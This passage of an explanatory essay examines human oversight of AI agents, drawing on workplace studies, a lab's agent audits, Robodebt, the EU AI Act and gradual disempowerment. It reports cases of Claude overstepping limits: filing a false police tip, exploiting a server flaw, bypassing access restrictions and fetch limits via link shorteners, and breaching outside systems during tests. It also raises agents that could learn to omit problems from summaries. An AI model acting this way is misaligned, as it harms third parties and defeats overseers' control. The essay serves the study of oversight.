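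The companies' own measures wouldn't have revealed such a loss. Many first counted how many employees used the tools, and later how many hours the tools saved, but neither figure measures whether anyone catches mistakes. Armstrong and Shah also warn that employees can pass off AI output as sound analysis, because colleagues usually take each other's work on trust and seldom trace an error back to its source. In terms of the economic models, such an employee has little to lose by not checking. Armstrong and Shah suggest random checks like the extra screenings at airports, which help keep security staff attentive.

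People can supervise a system and still keep control of it. Zeta, a technology company in the study, uses a language model to sort customers' messages by topic, but an older kind of program sends a fixed reply for each topic. Zeta chose this setup because it couldn't predict exactly what the language model would write. Staff had decided what every reply would say before any customer wrote in.

Most of the tools in the study drafted text or answered questions, and the companies began to discuss agents only near the end of the research. Armstrong and Shah expect agents to extend supervisory work into new fields. They point out that such jobs vary widely, from nuclear plant operators, whose work is well paid and absorbing, to people who mind factory machines, who often earn less and whose jobs employers struggle to fill. A company that treats reviewing an agent's work as a minor chore may struggle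 to keep people who are good at it.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

In their fieldwork, Passi and Singh examined three ways of overseeing an agent: steering it before it starts, monitoring it while it runs, and auditing its work afterwards. To do any of these well, people need to know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, have some control over it, and be able to step in before a mistake spreads. The agents Passi and Singh observed mostly offered ways to step in, such as a pause button or a request for approval. These are easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done, but without that account people can't tell when to step in.

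The laboratory found in an audit that a single fruit fly had been used to represent a whole group. An audit like that requires a record linking the result to the steps that produced it. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute, because a model's account of its reasoning can sound convincing even when it is incomplete or wrong.

Another task shows what monitoring requires. The agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air at each moment in a video. Ryo, the lead researcher, began with a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something has already gone wrong.

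The agent then had to calculate the leg's speed, smooth out the noise and label the leg as swinging whenever its speed passed a threshold. The labels make sense only while the fly is walking, so the agent also had to align them with a separate record of when it walked. The programming languages Python and MATLAB number items differently, with Python starting from zero and MATLAB from one. If the agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame, but the code still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

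Ryo knew about the numbering problem and which few signals to look at. Someone without that knowledge could watch every step on the same screen and see nothing wrong. Passi and Singh therefore want designers to show people the signs of a serious mistake instead of a complete log.

The team also couldn't agree on how much to tell the agent in advance. A short instruction gave it the goal and the data and left it to find a method. A long one also supplied intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In one small test, the agent did slightly worse with the short instruction, but the long one cost more to run. The researchers also worried that a long instruction could "smuggle a solution" into what was meant to be a test of the agent. A company doesn't mind giving its agent the solution, but someone has to work it out first, and that may take much of the time the agent was supposed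 to save.

| | What the person needs | Why it is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Steering beforehand | Enough knowledge to foresee mistakes, and settings that prevent them | Spelling out the method can take nearly as long as doing the work |
| Monitoring during the work | A few clear signs of trouble, in time to act | The agent works faster than people can follow |
| Auditing afterwards | A record that links the result to the agent's steps | Logs are long and scattered, and some damage can't be undone |

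This was a favourable setting for oversight. The team's job was to evaluate agents, its members knew the correct methods, and they could rerun a task if it failed. They mostly examined the agents' work after each run rather than continuously. A finance department closing its books at month-end would have less time and would probably look less closely.

Passi and Singh also argue that an organisation must decide in advance who can stop an agent, withdraw its passwords, demand its logs or refuse its results. Ruth's old company never decided this. An employee who spotted a strange payment there might report it to IT, which would say that finance handles payments, and the agent would keep paying in the meantime.

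### Approval that becomes a formality

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Passi also did the laboratory fieldwork, so the two publications aren't independent.

When nobody directs the work, people can stop paying attention to what they approve after repeated requests in a single session. Over months or years, people who no longer do the work can also lose the skills to judge it. The evidence for the short-term problem is stronger, since Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after dozens of approval requests. The evidence that experienced staff lose their skills is mixed, so that risk may be overstated.

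Part of the trouble is that the person using an agent wants the task finished but is also supposed to stop the agent when something looks wrong. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit when it goes through. In Ruth's company, that would mean a manager who gets a bonus for paying suppliers quickly shouldn't approve the agent's work.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals could shape the agents themselves. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on how users respond. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training could favour such summaries, and the next reviewer would have even less reason to look closely. Each step is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present the loop only as a possibility. Researchers could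 test for it by checking whether later versions of an agent omit more problems from their summaries as their approval rates rise.

A company can look for signs that approval has become a formality. Reviewers may take no longer over complicated work than over simple work, disagree with the agent less as the day goes on, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. In Lena's case, the sign might be 200 invoices approved in four seconds. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. If Lena learned that her employer was timing her, she could open each batch and wait before approving it, still without checking the invoices. A test with planted errors is harder to cheat, and a company could respond to a missed error with a break or training instead of a penalty.

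Some people expect the problem to fade as users get used to agents, just as they learned when to trust a search engine. Mitchell and colleagues reply that an agent acts, so someone has to follow its plan as it unfolds, whereas a search engine only returns a page for someone to judge. This difference doesn't rule out adaptation, and some experienced users of Claude Code may already have found a better way to supervise it than approving every step.

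Others argue that oversight will matter less as developers get better at making AI systems do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has yet demonstrated systems reliable enough for that, and that users' needs can conflict. A further difficulty is that a system can follow its instructions perfectly when the instructions are wrong.

### Robodebt: a rule that officials failed to stop

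Robodebt was a scheme that the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a government removing human checks from decisions about people.

The tax office knew people's annual earnings, but their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with what people had reported. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six months. She truthfully reported no income in those 13 fortnights. The formula assigned A$1,000 of income to every fortnight of the year, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 and to owe the government money.

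Before the scheme, compliance officers looked into mismatches like this and could ask employers for pay records. Under the automated system, the department asked the recipient to explain the mismatch online, sometimes for a job that had ended years earlier. If she didn't reply or couldn't find her payslips, the system could calculate a debt from the average. Without staff looking into each mismatch, the department went from about 20,000 cases a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

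The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. The only remaining check on many calculations was the person who supposedly owed the money. That person couldn't compel an employer to hand over records and might not have received the government's letter.

Several groups could have directed the scheme better. Ministers and senior officials had the authority to choose a lawful rule. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the law, but the Cabinet proposal said that no new legislation was needed. The scheme was expected to save more than A$1 billion, and the commission found that officials repeatedly failed to act on doubts about whether it was legal. Compliance officers could see that individual debts were wrong and warned their managers, but they had no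 power to stop the scheme. Tribunal members ruled against some debts from 2017, but the department didn't appeal, so those rulings settled individual cases and didn't lead to a court judgment on the whole scheme.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and then conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The unlawful debts came to about A$1.7 billion and affected more than 400,000 people.

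A compliance officer with payslips would have caught many of the false debts, because payslips show what someone earned each fortnight. But an officer told to apply the average would have reached the same unlawful result as the computer, more slowly. Having people check individual cases would have reduced the harm, but someone in authority also needed to correct the planning decision to use the average.

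### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, an AI agent sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. People had written Robodebt's rule, but it seems that nobody had decided this agent should contact the police.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, and Claude filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after Claude sent it.

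The people who set up the exercise could have directed it by giving Claude copies of web pages, blocking it from submitting forms, or drawing the pages from a list that someone had checked. Instead, they left the choice of page to chance and the choice of task to Claude, so nobody made the planning decision. They most likely did this to cover more pages. A model that invents its own tasks can cover far more than staff could prepare by hand, and having a person approve each form would have removed much of that advantage.

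Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. The report also describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

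In the link-shortening cases, someone had directed Claude by limiting what its tool could fetch, and Claude found a way past the limit. Anthropic calls it "persistence" when Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction. So a company that sets a rule still has to check whether its agent obeys it, as Ruth does with her sample.

Checking can be very hard at this scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. An outside partner had built the tests and Anthropic was evaluating its own model, so each side could easily have assumed that the other had checked the connection.

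Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case, which dated from January, only in August, while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. The review found no other cases as severe.

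If a person spent one minute on each of those 9.2 million transcripts, the review would take about 77 years of full-time work. Anthropic had little choice but to use software, which meant relying on Claude to find Claude's misconduct. The review found the four known cases again, which is some evidence that it worked. It is weaker evidence that the review would find unfamiliar cases, because people already knew how to describe those four. Having people read a random sample of the transcripts that the software cleared would give a better idea of what it misses.

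Anthropic has since ended live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Cutting off web access is more dependable than changing the training, because it doesn't require the model to recognise when to stop or a reviewer to notice when it hasn't. However, it doesn't help a company whose agent needs the web.

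### Who takes the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which the person nearest an automated system takes the blame for its failure, even though that person had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the system's reputation.

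One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misjudged what was happening and reduced the emergency cooling. Public accounts put much of the blame on them, although the designers had given them a misleading light.

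Passi and Singh see the same danger for people who supervise agents. A company can name an employee as the responsible person but give her only an approval button and a log she has no time to read. After an accident, the company can point to her approval and blame her for a failure she had little chance to prevent.

In a moral crumple zone, blame falls on someone who couldn't have done much. Almost the opposite seems to have happened with ALEX-3, the fictional AI employee. Some managers assigned part of their own responsibility to the software, even though they had the documents in front of them and could have checked them more carefully.

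The right remedy depends on whether the person is able to direct the agent. A manager who can check the agent's work but doesn't bother may improve if the company makes her personally answerable for its mistakes. Making an employee answerable when she can't see the logs or stop the agent would only make her easier to blame. Naming an owner for every agent therefore helps only if the owner also gets the time, information and authority to direct it.

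Both can happen to the same person. Ruth's successor might feel that the agent is responsible for the matching and so not check it, then find after a fraud that everyone else holds her responsible. She could fairly be given some of the blame for approving payments without reading them. But nobody had told her about the weekly sample, and the managers who let it lapse would deserve some of the blame too.

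### The legal duty to oversee

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong;
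- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- step in and stop it safely.

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. As written, this requirement covers most of what Passi and Singh found missing.

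The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

The wording on automation bias is unusual because few laws name a psychological tendency. It requires that people be able to stay aware of the bias, but Vicente and Matute's mixed results with warnings suggest that awareness may not be enough. Mitchell and colleagues complain more broadly that rules of this kind set out what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone could realistically do it at every decision.

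The Act's reach is also limited. An agent that matches invoices would probably not count as high-risk. Recovering welfare payments is on the list of high-risk uses, but the Act's definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. The duty would probably not apply to a formula as simple as Robodebt's, even though Robodebt did far more damage than many systems the duty covers.

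Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, raised a more basic objection in 2022, before the Act became law. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. Worse, the policies can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable, because an agency that faces doubts about it can reply that an official always has the final say. The flawed algorithm then goes into use, and the official can be blamed for its mistakes.

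Green proposed that an agency should instead have to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public or its representatives could then examine the case and reject it.

One reply is that weak oversight should be improved. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite Green's work, propose dozens of measures, from making reviewers record their own view first to rotating them between tasks. They also rely on a condition from earlier research that overseers must want to do the job well, have the skill for it and be rewarded for doing it well. But a long list of measures could itself make a bad system look respectable, unless someone tests whether they work in the organisation that adopts them.

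A defender of the Act could also point out that high-risk systems must meet requirements separate from Article 14 on risk management, data quality and accuracy, so a provider can't lawfully offer a human reviewer in place of a sound system. How far this answers Green will depend on enforcement, since regulators can more easily confirm that a company has appointed an overseer than judge whether a system is accurate enough.

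Robodebt partly supports both sides. Removing compliance officers made the scheme much more harmful, which is a reason to require human checks. But an official's signature on each debt notice could have made averaging look more legitimate without making it lawful, and Green's test might have stopped the scheme before it began. The two approaches are compatible. Article 14 already requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and regulators could take that to require evidence, such as the share of planted errors that a company's reviewers catch under normal working conditions.

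### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argued in 2025 that people could lose influence over whole societies in a similar way, through many separate decisions to hand work to AI. They called this "gradual disempowerment". It doesn't require an AI system to rebel, or even to make a mistake.

EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) summarises how competition to delegate to AI can reduce people's influence. A company that delegates well gains an advantage, so its rivals delegate too. As companies depend less on people's labour, workers lose income and bargaining power. Governments that depend less on people's work and participation have less reason to respond to what people want. Economic power can also shape politics and culture, as the tobacco industry's did, so a loss of influence in one area can speed up the loss in others.

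Each decision to delegate work to an agent could make sense to the person making it, even though that person isn't deciding how much influence people should have over the economy. For example, a finance director who lets an agent choose suppliers may save money, and refusing while competitors went ahead would put the company at a disadvantage.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that this would happen if developers succeeded in making AI systems that reliably do what their users want. People could then ask their own systems to warn them about a loss of influence and help them prevent it. This objection is serious, but it works best for people who have capable AI systems and still have enough bargaining power to act on the advice. Robodebt did what the officials in charge of it wanted, but this did not protect the people who received its letters.

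The idea is also hard to test, because Kulveit and colleagues give no probability or timetable. They propose tracking AI's share of economic output, its role in major corporate decisions, its share of cultural content and its use in law and policy, but they don't say what level of any of these should cause alarm. AI's share of output could rise a lot while voters and courts kept control of how people used it. They discuss remedies including limits on AI autonomy in some areas and taxes on AI-generated revenue. They accept that these could sacrifice some of AI's benefits and might do little without international agreement.

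So far, researchers have observed only some of the early steps. Armstrong and Shah found people moving into supervisory work, but no significant layoffs linked to generative AI at the companies they studied. Most of those companies were large, established firms in their first three years of using the technology, so the result is weak evidence about newer firms or about what agents will do. Experiments and usage records show people accepting AI systems' choices without much scrutiny. None of this shows that governments or companies have become less responsive to people because AI has replaced their labour.

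If Kulveit and colleagues are right, corrections to institutions' behaviour should become rarer or slower as institutions come to depend less on people. Bad behaviour by an institution wouldn't be enough to show this. The Australian government ignored welfare recipients' complaints for years while using nothing more advanced than a formula, but recipients, lawyers, journalists and tribunal members eventually forced it to stop. Researchers could look for a decline in such corrections by recording how often people who challenge an automated decision get it changed, how long that takes, and whether a successful challenge changes the rule for everyone else.
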